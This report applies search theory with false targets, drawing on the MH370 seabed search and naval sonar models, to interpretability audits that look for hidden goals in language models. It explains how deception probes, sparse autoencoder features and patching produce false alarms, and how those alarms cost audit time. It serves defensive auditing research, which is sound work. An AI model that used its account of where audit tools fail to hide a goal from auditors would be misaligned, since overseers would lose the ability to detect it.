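# Search theory with false targets, applied to interpretability audits

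## Searching with a sensor that raises false contacts

Search theory is the branch of operations research that studies how to allocate limited effort to find a hidden object. Most of its early results assume a sensor that either picks up the object or registers nothing. Real sensors also respond to other things, and somebody has to spend time ruling each of them out. A smaller body of work, on search with false targets, includes that time in the search plan. People who look inside a neural network for a hidden goal face a similar problem. They need to know how much an hour of work raises their chance of detecting the goal, after accounting for time spent on false alarms.

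The search for Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared on 8 March 2014, is a good undersea example. Between October 2014 and January 2017, ships covered more than 120,000 square kilometres of the southern Indian Ocean floor, mostly with towed side-scan sonar, which builds a coarse picture of the seabed from echoes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau ran the search and reported the results in *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017). Analysts marked 661 places that stood out from their surroundings and graded 618 as unlikely to be related to the aircraft, 41 as possibly related and two as of high interest. The crews took a closer look at 82, and none was the aircraft. The two of high interest were a field of rocks and the iron and coal remains of a wooden ship.

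Inspecting contacts more closely was slow. ATSB's *MH370*, a fact sheet from July 2015, describes the routine for a contact of high interest. A vehicle first passed 35 to 50 metres above the seabed to get a sharper sonar image, and if that looked promising, it returned at 8 to 10 metres to take photographs. For 39 sites, many in difficult terrain, the crews used a remotely operated vehicle with a video camera, which often needed around five hours per site. At that rate, the 39 sites would take about 195 hours.

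The *target* is the thing being sought. *Broad search*, or scanning, is the first stage, which covers many places with little effort at each, and a *contact* is anything it reports as possibly the target. *Investigation* is the second stage, which takes more effort and decides whether a contact is the target. A contact that turns out not to be the target is a *false contact*, whatever caused it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) makes the same distinction between detecting an object and recognising it as the one sought. Recognition usually requires someone to go and look, but the book gives an example where it doesn't. The International Ice Patrol's radar picks up ships as well as icebergs, and its operators can discard the ships without sighting them by working out each object's course and speed from overlapping sweeps.

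A sensor's *sensitivity* is the probability that it raises a contact when it covers the target. The MH370 crews checked theirs by towing the sonar four times over a shipwreck they had already found, and concluded that on fairly smooth seabed they would very probably see a debris field 200 metres square. For the search as a whole, the ATSB put its confidence of detection above 95 per cent where the sonar data were good, at a nominal 70 per cent where they were poorer, and at zero in the gaps. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items on which a detector raises an alarm. It is easy to misread because harmless items are usually so numerous. A detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, run over 10,000 harmless items, raises about 100 false contacts, and if there is only one target, at most one of the detector's contacts is correct.

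What follows assumes that if a target is present, scanning with effort z raises it as a contact with probability 1 − e^(−z). Effort is the *detection rate* λ, the rate at which scanning raises the real target, multiplied by the hours of scanning. *Optimal Search for an Object with a Random Lifetime* (Nakai, 1982) uses this form for an object hidden in one of several boxes. An effort of 1 gives a 63 per cent chance, 2 gives 86 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent, so each further hour adds less than the one before. The formula includes only scanning hours, but a search leader must also spend hours on investigation, so she needs the *effective detection rate*, which is the detection rate per hour of scanning and investigation combined.

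### Objects, noise and the target's own traces

The search effort a false contact wastes depends on what caused it. In *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts* (1974), James Dobbie, an analyst under contract to the US Office of Naval Research, drew the basic distinction between false contacts caused by real objects and those caused by noise. For a ship hunting a submerged submarine with active sonar, the real objects include wrecks, sea mounts, whales and decoys. Noise comes from fluctuations in the equipment or in the water the sound passes through.

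The difference is that an object can carry a mark. Once a crew has identified a wreck, it records the position, perhaps with a buoy, and ignores the wreck from then on. The term *false target* covers this case alone: a false contact caused by a real, lasting object that searchers can mark once they have identified it. A *noise contact* has no object behind it. Nothing stays in place to mark, and the same patch of water can produce another one tomorrow. (A whale falls between the two, since a camera can identify it but no buoy will keep it marked.)

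The natural measure for false targets is the *false-target density* δ, the expected number in a region. For noise, it is the *noise-contact rate* ν, the number of noise contacts per hour of scanning. The *investigation time* τ is the mean time needed to rule out one false contact of either kind. Suppose a region holds 20 wrecks and each false contact takes five hours to rule out. Investigating the wrecks takes at most 100 hours, however long the search goes on. If the sensor also produces one noise contact in every ten hours of scanning, investigating the noise adds another 100 hours for every 200 hours of scanning, with no upper limit as the search continues.

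Noise contacts are also harder to dismiss than contacts from real objects such as rocks. A camera sent to a rock will show the rock, but a camera sent to a noise contact shows empty water, which is also what it shows when the target is there and the operator has not yet found it. *Optimal Investigating Search Maximizing the Detection Probability* (Iida, Hohzaki and Kaiho, 1997) points out that the investigation usually yields no positive information that the contact is false. The searcher has to give up at some point, and may be giving up on the real target. The paper compares this process to sampling with replacement, because the searcher may later investigate an abandoned contact again without recognizing it.

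Some false contacts come from the target itself. A submarine can expel chemicals that react with the water to form a cloud of bubbles, which reflects sonar much as a hull does. A crashed airliner also produces false contacts, though unintentionally. *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets* (McCray, 2017), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, considers a search for the piece of fuselage that holds the flight recorder, in which the tail, wings and engines are false targets. These pieces tend to lie near the recorder, so finding one is useful. A submarine's decoy also shows that a submarine has been nearby, but it is meant to draw the searcher away. False contacts generated by the target also complicate the mathematics. Dobbie solved the case of a moving target that generates them when the target moves in response to the searcher, but had to leave it open when the target moves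 independently.

### The false-target models since 1971

Search theory goes back to the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to detect hostile submarines. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the theory to papers that the mathematician Bernard Koopman published from 1946 on. When Dobbie reviewed the literature in 1971, he found that most authors had asked how false targets would affect an existing search plan, or what to do with a contact once it had occurred. Very few had asked how to plan a search when false contacts are expected.

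A 1971 paper by Lawrence Stone and James Stanshine has been called the first serious attempt at a theory. They assumed that real objects cause the false contacts, that the searcher can mark each one, and that the searcher, after starting to investigate a contact, continues until it is identified. From these assumptions, they derived the expected time to find the target. In 1972, Stone, Stanshine and Persinger extended the work to false targets that follow a Poisson distribution, as happens when objects are scattered independently.

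Dobbie's *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* (1973) is partly a criticism of Stone and Stanshine's theory. A plan fixed in advance ignores how many false targets the crew has already found, and in general the best plan depends on that number. For example, if the crew knows that an area holds exactly ten wrecks, each wreck it marks leaves one fewer to mistake for the target, and the plan should take this into account. The only exception is when the number of false targets follows a Poisson distribution, because finding and removing one then leaves the distribution of the remaining number unchanged. The simplicity of Stone and Stanshine's theory therefore depends on the Poisson assumption. Without it, Dobbie found the problem hard to write down and harder to solve, and he illustrated his method with a single small example.

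Stone collected the results in his book *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975), which won that year's Lanchester Prize in operations research. Research then turned mainly to moving targets and the use of computers, according to Stone's *What's Happened in Search Theory Since the 1975 Lanchester Prize?* (1989). A few researchers continued to work on false contacts. Kalbaugh's *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* (1993) covers a searcher who has no second stage and must decide immediately, with known error rates, whether to commit to a contact. In Japan, a separate line of research dealt with noise and with when to break off an investigation. Komiya, Iida and Hohzaki's *An Optimal Investigation in Two Stage Search with Recognition Errors* (2006) noted that earlier studies had treated false objects or noise but not both, although they occur together in real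 operations. Its model includes both and also allows the investigator to reach the wrong verdict. As late as 2017, McCray knew of no recent method for optimising a search with false targets and started from the papers of the early 1970s.

### From the seabed to a neural network

A chatbot's neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, one layer after another. Each list marks a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the property, fit a boundary between the two groups, and score new activations by which side of the boundary they fall on. A score above a threshold chosen by the user counts as an alarm. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the property, which are hard to get when nobody knows what to look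 for.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such labels. Researchers train this second network to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be nonzero at a time. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in activation space. If an entry is active mainly on texts that share a theme, researchers take its direction to represent that theme and call it a *feature*. A single autoencoder can have many thousands of features, or millions. People or other language models read the texts on which each feature is most active and then name it.

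Here, an *interpretability audit* means examining a trained model with tools like these to find out whether it has a hidden goal. A hidden goal is an objective that the model acquired in training and that its ordinary answers do not reveal. Running a probe over a large body of text or listing features by theme takes little effort, but establishing what a hit means takes skilled people a lot of time. These steps correspond to the two stages of the search scheme, as the table shows.

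| Search model | Undersea search | Interpretability audit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The missing aircraft | An internal representation or mechanism of a hidden goal |
| Region | A stretch of seabed | The layers, features and prompts that the scan covers |
| Scanning effort | Hours of sonar towing, weighted by detection rate | Hours spent running probes on fresh material or sorting features, weighted in the same way |
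| Contact | A shape on the sonar image | A probe score above the threshold, or a feature with a suspicious theme |
| Investigation | A dive with a camera | Reading the texts that activate the feature; altering the feature and observing the model's output |
| False target | A rock or an old wreck | A stable feature with a harmless meaning, which auditors can log and skip |
| Noise contact | A fluctuation in the equipment or the water | A high score that arises by chance in one sample and has no stable feature behind it |
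| Contact from the target itself | Other wreckage; a decoy | A feature that is active because of the hidden goal but is not the goal, such as one for concealment |

The search theorists named above wrote about submarines, mines, wrecks and aircraft. This report applies their models to interpretability audits without relying on a published example of doing so, so the pairings between the two fields need to be justified.

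Search theory suits audits better than searches at sea in one respect, because a finished model's weights do not change while auditors examine it. The theory of stationary targets therefore applies, and the work on false targets was developed furthest for that case.

The exponential law carries over less easily to audits. A ship that covers the same ground twice gets a partly new chance of detection because its height, its angle and the state of the water have changed, but a probe run twice on the same activations gives the same score. Effort in an audit therefore adds to z only when it brings in something new, such as other prompts, another layer or a probe trained on different data.

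Marking has a similar weakness. A newly trained autoencoder can divide the same activations into a different set of features, so the auditor's log of harmless features may no longer apply, whereas rocks remain in the same place when a crew changes its sonar.

Dobbie also treated the chance of a wrong verdict as negligible, which is reasonable for a photograph of a shipwreck taken at eight metres but much less so for a person deciding what a feature means. The model of Komiya and colleagues is probably closer to an audit. In their worked examples, an investigator who reaches a verdict dismisses a true target with probability 0.4 and accepts a false object with the same probability. These values are illustrative, not measured, and the theory doesn't determine what they would be for an auditor.

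Finally, Dobbie's stationary model assumes that exactly one target lies in the region. The MH370 crews knew that there was an aircraft to find, but not whether it was in the area they searched. An auditor does not even know whether there is a goal to find, and any detection probability from these models is conditional on the goal existing.

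## Why probes and features raise false contacts

A seabed search plan starts from an estimate of how many wrecks lie there or how often the equipment produces noise. An auditor of a neural network usually has neither estimate and has to start with what causes probes and features to raise false contacts. Researchers have described at least seven causes. Some produce false contacts that an auditor can log once and then skip, while others produce a new set on every run.

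### Probes that respond to something else

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training texts. If the deceptive texts also differ from the honest ones in tone or setting, the probe may pick up the tone or the setting, and it will then raise alarms on harmless texts that share it.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in deception probes, mostly on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. It starts with a probe from earlier work. To train this probe, researchers present a short factual statement as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the model's activations which instruction came before the statement. The researchers leave out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of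 each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. But an instruction to play a deceiver may change more than the intention to deceive. For example, it may also push the model towards invention, and the probe did flag many harmless pieces of fiction.

The probe also flagged honest answers. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who protects the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe rated the answer deceptive. A second probe, trained with instructions about outright lying, rated it honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the first probe responds when the model departs from its role, so it flags a spokesperson who admits a fault.

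They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, where chance is 0.5. On questions that the model can answer correctly but is under pressure to lie about, the first probe had an AUC of 0.374, so honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones.

To find out what drives such results, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUC between probes, the layer 2.7 per cent, the statements 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens 0.6 per cent. In a repeat on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent. These percentages are not shares of the false alarms. The researchers conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content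 of the statements. The figures fit a less favourable explanation equally well, that the probe learns incidental differences specific to each instruction pair. Under either explanation, the two sentences a researcher wrote as instructions largely determine what the probe detects.

An auditor can expose a correlate by running the probe on harmless texts that contain it, such as fiction, role-play, or honest answers from someone with a reason to lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained seven control probes on harmless behaviours such as joking and role-play, and these scored texts differently from the deception probes. Choosing the best instruction pair for each dataset raised the mean AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose the pairs after seeing the results. The best single probe for all datasets reached only 0.721. In a further test on artificial data, where they knew the type of deception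 in advance, the probe matched to that type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. An auditor looking for an unknown goal can't match the probe to it, so should expect performance closer to 0.721.

A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising its labels. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. A linear probe can therefore perfectly fit a few hundred texts in a space of several thousand dimensions, even if the labels are random. Testing on new texts usually exposes this, but it can fail to because the same words appear again. For example, a probe for parts of speech can memorise the tag for each word and still do well on new sentences.

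Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. In their *control task*, each word gets a random tag and keeps it in every context, so "love" might always count as a noun. The network never learned these tags, so any success in predicting them should come from the probe. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, they found linear probes more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still includes the measure.

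Hewitt and Liang's test has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses a prompt to extract tags from the model. It scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by their measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that activations contain nothing about a random task. Activations do record which word they belong to, and that is enough to predict the tag if each word has a fixed random one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that such a control task looks nothing like natural language, since the best strategy is pure memorisation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, preferred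 to measure how much information it takes to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations.

Researchers still use control probes, but they now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor could likewise train a control probe on shuffled labels for the suspected goal. If the real probe barely beats the control, its alarms mostly reflect the particular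 texts in its training set, and retraining it on other texts will produce different alarms.

Even a probe that passes these tests may use only one of many directions that would work equally well. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The best linear probes distinguished the two kinds of argument with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The team then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. From the number of rounds, they estimated that there were 20 deception directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

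One broad difference between the two sets of arguments, spread thinly over many coordinates, would also produce a hundred directions, because each round removes only one dimension. The directions therefore need not be a hundred separate representations of deception. The difference may also be something other than deception. The models argued for wrong answers because a prompt told them to, and Boxo and colleagues concede that this may not capture true deception.

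Each direction found in this way is at right angles to the earlier ones, so two probes can agree on the training texts and disagree elsewhere. An auditor can test for this by training several equally accurate probes and reading the texts on which they disagree. Running many probes also makes a false alarm more likely. If each probe has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, at least one of 20 probes raises an alarm on 18 per cent of harmless texts, and at least one of 100 does so on 63 per cent. Real probes are less independent than this. When Natarajan and colleagues compared 16 probes for different types of deception, the scores fell into only four groups.

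### Features with nothing learned behind them

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same kind of test for neural networks, by running the whole analysis on a network that cannot have learned anything and checking whether it still gives a result.

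In the paper, researchers trained probes to read from the activations of BERT, an early language model, whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers 100 times and trained new probes on each random network. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better on any layer than the probes on the random networks. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can pick out words like "awful", which reveal a lot about a review.

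The test compares the real network's score with the scores of B random networks. If b of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this strong when there is nothing to find. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual limit of 0.05, provided none of them scores as high as the real one. The test can also detect real findings. In the paper's experiment with probes that predict the location of places from their names, the final layers of the trained model, Pythia-160M, scored well above versions with random layers.

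Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to identify where each feature was active using only its description. For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well on the random copies as on the trained network. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers.

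Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Any one word or topic is absent from most passages, and multiplying activations by a random matrix preserves this pattern, so an autoencoder can recover it even if the network has learned nothing. Many of the resulting features are active on only one word, which makes them easy to describe. A second check is therefore to measure how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in the random copies the features stayed tied to a few words. Heap and colleagues add that autoencoders may well find more in trained networks than in random ones without the average description score showing it. The scores did separate trained from random networks better in the smaller models.

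*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the networks, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, unchanged and restricted the autoencoder's training. It either fixed parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values or limited how far its directions could move. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for the quality of feature descriptions, against 0.90 for full training. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a known concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features. The closest matches mostly came from the mildest restriction, which let each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start. With the directions completely fixed, fact editing dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore improves fact editing, but a good score doesn't show that the network uses a particular feature.

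They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The best type recovered 43 per cent. A hidden goal that seldom affects the model's behaviour would be among the rare features, so an autoencoder may miss it and still return many features that look meaningful.

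A real feature can also have the wrong description. A feature is named from its top examples, which are a tiny and unusual part of the texts that activate it. A feature that responds most strongly to scenes of concealment may also respond weakly to card tricks, wrapped presents and hats. An auditor who sees only the top examples has a contact that the other examples would have ruled out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the term "interpretability illusion" for such cases to a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that individual neurons in BERT could falsely appear to encode a concept.

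Newer methods for writing labels test them on weaker examples too. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from at most 15 of its strongest texts. A second copy of the model then used the description to sort 100 other texts, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that did not. This catches the worst labels, but a score of 0.90 still leaves ten texts in the wrong group. If all ten activate the feature, the label misses a fifth of the activating texts in the sample, and the score doesn't show which texts those are.

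A high score is also no evidence that the network learned the concept. One of the restricted autoencoders produced a feature labeled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". An auditor looking for a hidden tendency to flatter would have to investigate that feature. She can check a label by reading texts that activate the feature at all strengths, including weakly, and by repeating this on a different collection of texts.

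### Interventions that open an idle pathway

All the evidence so far is correlational, showing that a probe or feature is active when something else is present. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers change it and observe the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the answer hardly changed this, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results agree with it. When they removed single features, predictions based on correlation got the direction of the change right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, which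 is worse than chance. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activations, were right in 91 to 97 per cent.

Interventions can also mislead. *Patching*, a common method, copies part of the activations from one run of the model into another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda for the finding that a patch can change the output by activating a pathway other than the one under study.

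Suppose, for example, that a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a text mentions money and −1 when it doesn't, but no later part of the network uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every ordinary text. A researcher suspects that the model represents money along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two coordinates equally. To test this, the researcher copies the diagonal value from a text about money, with activations (1, 0), into a text about something else, with activations (−1, 0). This patch adds 1 to both coordinates of the second text, which makes them (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in normal use. The test therefore makes the model appear to use the diagonal to represent money, although it doesn't do so in normal use.

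An auditor can check this by patching the two parts separately. Copying only the first coordinate has no effect because nothing downstream uses it, and copying only the second has no effect because it is 0 in both texts. If an effect appears only when the parts are patched together, the intervention has probably created it.

However, an auditor can't dismiss every idle pathway, because a hidden goal that acts only after a certain trigger would also be idle on ordinary texts. In the example, some unusual prompt might set the second coordinate to 1. The auditor would then have found something important by patching, but for the wrong reason, and would have to look for inputs that activate the pathway without the patch.

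Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two components that both copy the input, where the output is on if either component is on. Removing either one alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, so each looks irrelevant, but forcing one on while the input is off reveals its effect. In real networks, too, other parts sometimes take over when researchers remove one. An auditor who only removes components may therefore dismiss the real target, which is the recognition error that Komiya and colleagues built into their search model.

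### Chance hits in a long list

The last cause is the number of features tested, which can produce false contacts even if no single feature is flawed. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 harmless features for a link to some suspicious behaviour, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The expected number of false contacts is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting no false contacts is about 1 in 22,000. If there is also one real target, which the test finds with probability 0.9, the expected total is 10.9 contacts, of which 0.9, or about 8 per cent, are real. Features often overlap, so false contacts tend to come in groups, which makes their number less predictable but leaves the average at ten.

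The standard remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among everything a test reports. The most common way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of k × q/m, where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false findings she will accept. She then reports everything up to the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit. With 10,000 features and q at 10 per cent, a feature with a p-value of 0.001 is reported if at least 100 features, including that one, have p-values of 0.001 or lower. Chance alone would produce about ten p-values that low, which is 10 per cent of 100. A feature that stands alone needs a p-value of 0.00001 or lower. The limit is therefore stricter when there are fewer real effects. A hidden goal may involve only one or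 two features, which would face the strict limit and be easier to miss.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested features from an autoencoder on Pythia-70M, a very small model. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and gave each an artificial twin, with the same correlations to the other features but no link to the sentiment of film reviews. A feature counted as a finding only if it predicted sentiment better than its twin by a sufficient margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, 129 features passed, so about 13 of them could be false. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlation, but the test doesn't show this, because a feature can also fail when its effect is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. The guarantee on the false discovery rate also depends on treating the features as normally distributed,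 which is a rough fit for features that are zero most of the time. Testing only the most active features also leaves out the rare ones, where a hidden goal might be.

These methods protect only against chance associations. If a probe responds to fiction, that association is real, so its p-value gets smaller with more data and false discovery control would not filter it out.

### Which causes leave something to mark

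Each of the seven causes produces either false targets, which an auditor can mark, or noise contacts, which she can't. She can tell them apart by repeating the scan with new texts or a new random seed (the number that sets a training run's random starting values) and checking what happens to the contact.

| Cause | On a repeat scan | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The probe responds to a correlate | The alarm returns wherever the correlate occurs | False target |
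| The probe has memorised its labels | Retraining moves the alarms to other texts | Noise contact |
| Many directions classify equally well | A retrained probe may use another direction | Unclear |
| The feature reflects the text, not learning | Features tied to one word probably return; others may not | Unclear |
| The label fits only the top examples | The feature returns, and the corrected label still applies | False target |
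| The intervention opens an idle pathway | The same patch has the same effect | False target |
| A chance hit in a long list | The link disappears on new texts | Noise contact |

The classes assume that the auditor keeps the same autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features also appeared under other seeds. An auditor who retrains her autoencoder could therefore lose most of her log of harmless features, and false targets she had already dealt with would reappear under new numbers.

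Correlates fit the class of false targets, except that an auditor has to rule out a whole kind of text rather than a single object. A searcher can mark a wreck with a buoy, but an auditor who learns that her probe responds to fiction has to apply that knowledge to every new story. If she discounts the probe's responses to fiction, she may also miss the real target if the hidden goal shows up there.

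The idle pathway differs from the other six because it misleads the auditor during the investigation, after the scan has raised the contact. Recording it once keeps her from repeating the mistake with that patch, but another direction through the same pathway can mislead her again.

Chance hits are easier to deal with in an audit than noise is at sea. A crew whose camera finds empty water is left unsure, but an auditor can repeat the test on new texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this reduces the ten chance hits in the earlier example to an expected 0.01, while a real target that the test finds with probability 0.9 will usually pass again. The new texts must be independent of the old ones, because a chance hit recurs every time the test is run on the same data and so looks like a false target. A correlate passes the second test as easily as the target does, so it still needs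 a full investigation.

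## How false contacts use up search effort

Two formulas, one for noise contacts and one for false targets, show how much false contacts slow down an audit. They cover the simplest case, in which the auditor scans a single region evenly and every investigation reaches the right answer. Later sections cover multiple regions and inconclusive investigations.

### Noise takes a constant share of the time

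Suppose a searcher stops scanning whenever a contact appears, investigates it and then resumes. Iida and colleagues assume this, and also that no new contact arrives during an investigation. An hour of scanning raises ν noise contacts on average, and each takes τ hours to rule out, so every hour of scanning brings ντ hours of investigation with it. The searcher has to spend 1 + ντ hours to get one hour of scanning, which gives

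effective detection rate = λ/(1 + ντ).

In a total time T she scans for T/(1 + ντ) hours, and her chance of success is

P = 1 − exp(−λT/(1 + ντ)).

The factor 1 + ντ does not depend on T. If ντ is 3, false contacts take up three quarters of the searcher's time in both the first week and the tenth.

Moore's *Semi-Markov Models of Search in the Presence of Decoys* (1972) models a submarine searching for a high-value target among decoys. The decoys are real objects, but they keep moving, and the model assumes that the searcher soon loses track of those already classified. They therefore take up as much of the searcher's time as noise does. Moore's general formula for the mean time to reach the target also covers cases where several objects are in range at once. If at most one object is ever in range at a time, and search and classification times are exponentially distributed, the formula reduces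 to (1 + decoy rate × classification time)/target rate, the inverse of the effective detection rate above.

In one of Moore's examples, 20 decoys cut the probability of detecting the target within nine days from 0.6 to 0.2. A decoy takes five hours to classify on average. The speeds and detection ranges in the example imply that the submarine would meet a decoy about every two hours of searching and the target about every 236 hours. With these rates, the simple formula gives detection probabilities of 0.60 without decoys and 0.22 with them.

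### False targets cost a limited number of hours

Now suppose that the region holds δ false targets on average and that the scan raises each of them as readily as it raises the real target. After scanning effort z, the scan has raised each one with probability 1 − e^(−z), so the expected number raised is δ(1 − e^(−z)). Each costs τ hours, and only once, since the searcher marks it. The scanning itself takes z/λ hours. The expected total time is therefore

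T = z/λ + δτ(1 − e^(−z)).

The second term can approach δτ but never exceed it. McCray uses a more general version of this sum, which adds up the time over a map and lets the searcher break off an investigation. To get the chance of success for a given T, one solves the equation for z numerically and calculates 1 − e^(−z).

The effective detection rate now changes during the search. After effort z it is λ/(1 + λδτe^(−z)). It starts at λ/(1 + λδτ), the same as for noise at rate ν = λδ, and rises towards λ as the searcher marks more false targets. The mean total time until the scan flags the real target is 1/λ + δτ/2. The second term is half of δτ because each false target is as likely to turn up after the real target as before it.

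### A worked example

This example uses invented values, with a detection rate λ of 0.05 per hour, a budget T of 100 hours and an investigation time τ of 3 hours. The calculations are this report's own. The table compares a scan without false contacts, a scan of a region with 20 false targets, and a scan in which noise produces one false contact per hour of scanning.

| | No false contacts | 20 false targets | Noise, 1 per hour |
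|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of scanning out of 100 | 100 | 46 | 25 |
| Hours of investigation out of 100 | 0 | 54 | 75 |
| Scanning effort z | 5 | 2.3 | 1.25 |
| Chance of success in 100 hours | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Mean hours until the target is a contact | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Hours needed for a 50 per cent chance | 14 | 44 | 55 |
| Hours needed for a 99 per cent chance | 92 | 152 | 368 |

The false targets and the noise both start by producing one false contact per hour of scanning, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. After ten hours the chance of success is 0.12 in either case, so an auditor who has just begun would hardly notice a difference. By the end of the 100 hours, new false targets turn up only about once in ten hours of scanning, while the noise still produces one false contact per hour. To reach a 99 per cent chance of success, the auditor needs 60 more hours with false targets than with no false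 contacts, and 276 more with noise.

Both formulas use expected time, but the actual time varies. This variation matters little for noise. If noise contacts arrive at random and each takes exactly three hours, an exact calculation also gives 0.71. For false targets, the main uncertainty is how many there are. If the region holds 15, the chance of success is 0.94, and if it holds 25, the chance is 0.84. The objection in *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* to fixed plans matters less in a single region, because there is nowhere else to send the effort. The auditor can still use the number of false targets found so far to revise her estimate of the time she needs.

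The formulas also leave out the time to confirm the real target. If that takes another three hours, the chances fall from 0.90 to 0.89 and from 0.71 to 0.70. The omission matters more when confirmation takes much of the budget, as it might for a hidden goal that takes weeks to establish.

The assumption that the scan detects false targets as readily as the real one is harder to defend. McCray makes the same assumption, but notes that it is hard to know in advance how well a sensor will detect either kind. If the scan detects false targets twice as readily as the real one, the auditor meets them sooner and her chance drops from 0.90 to 0.87, but the limit of 60 hours stays the same.

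### What speeds up an audit

The noise formula depends on ν and τ only through their product, so halving the time per investigation helps exactly as much as halving the number of noise contacts, provided that neither change affects λ or makes the verdicts less reliable. In the example, either change raises the chance of success from 0.71 to 0.86. The gain is greater when ντ is large. Halving ντ raises the effective detection rate by 60 per cent if it starts at 3, but by less than 5 per cent if it starts at 0.1. An auditor who spends only a tenth as long on false contacts as on scanning would therefore do better to improve the scan.

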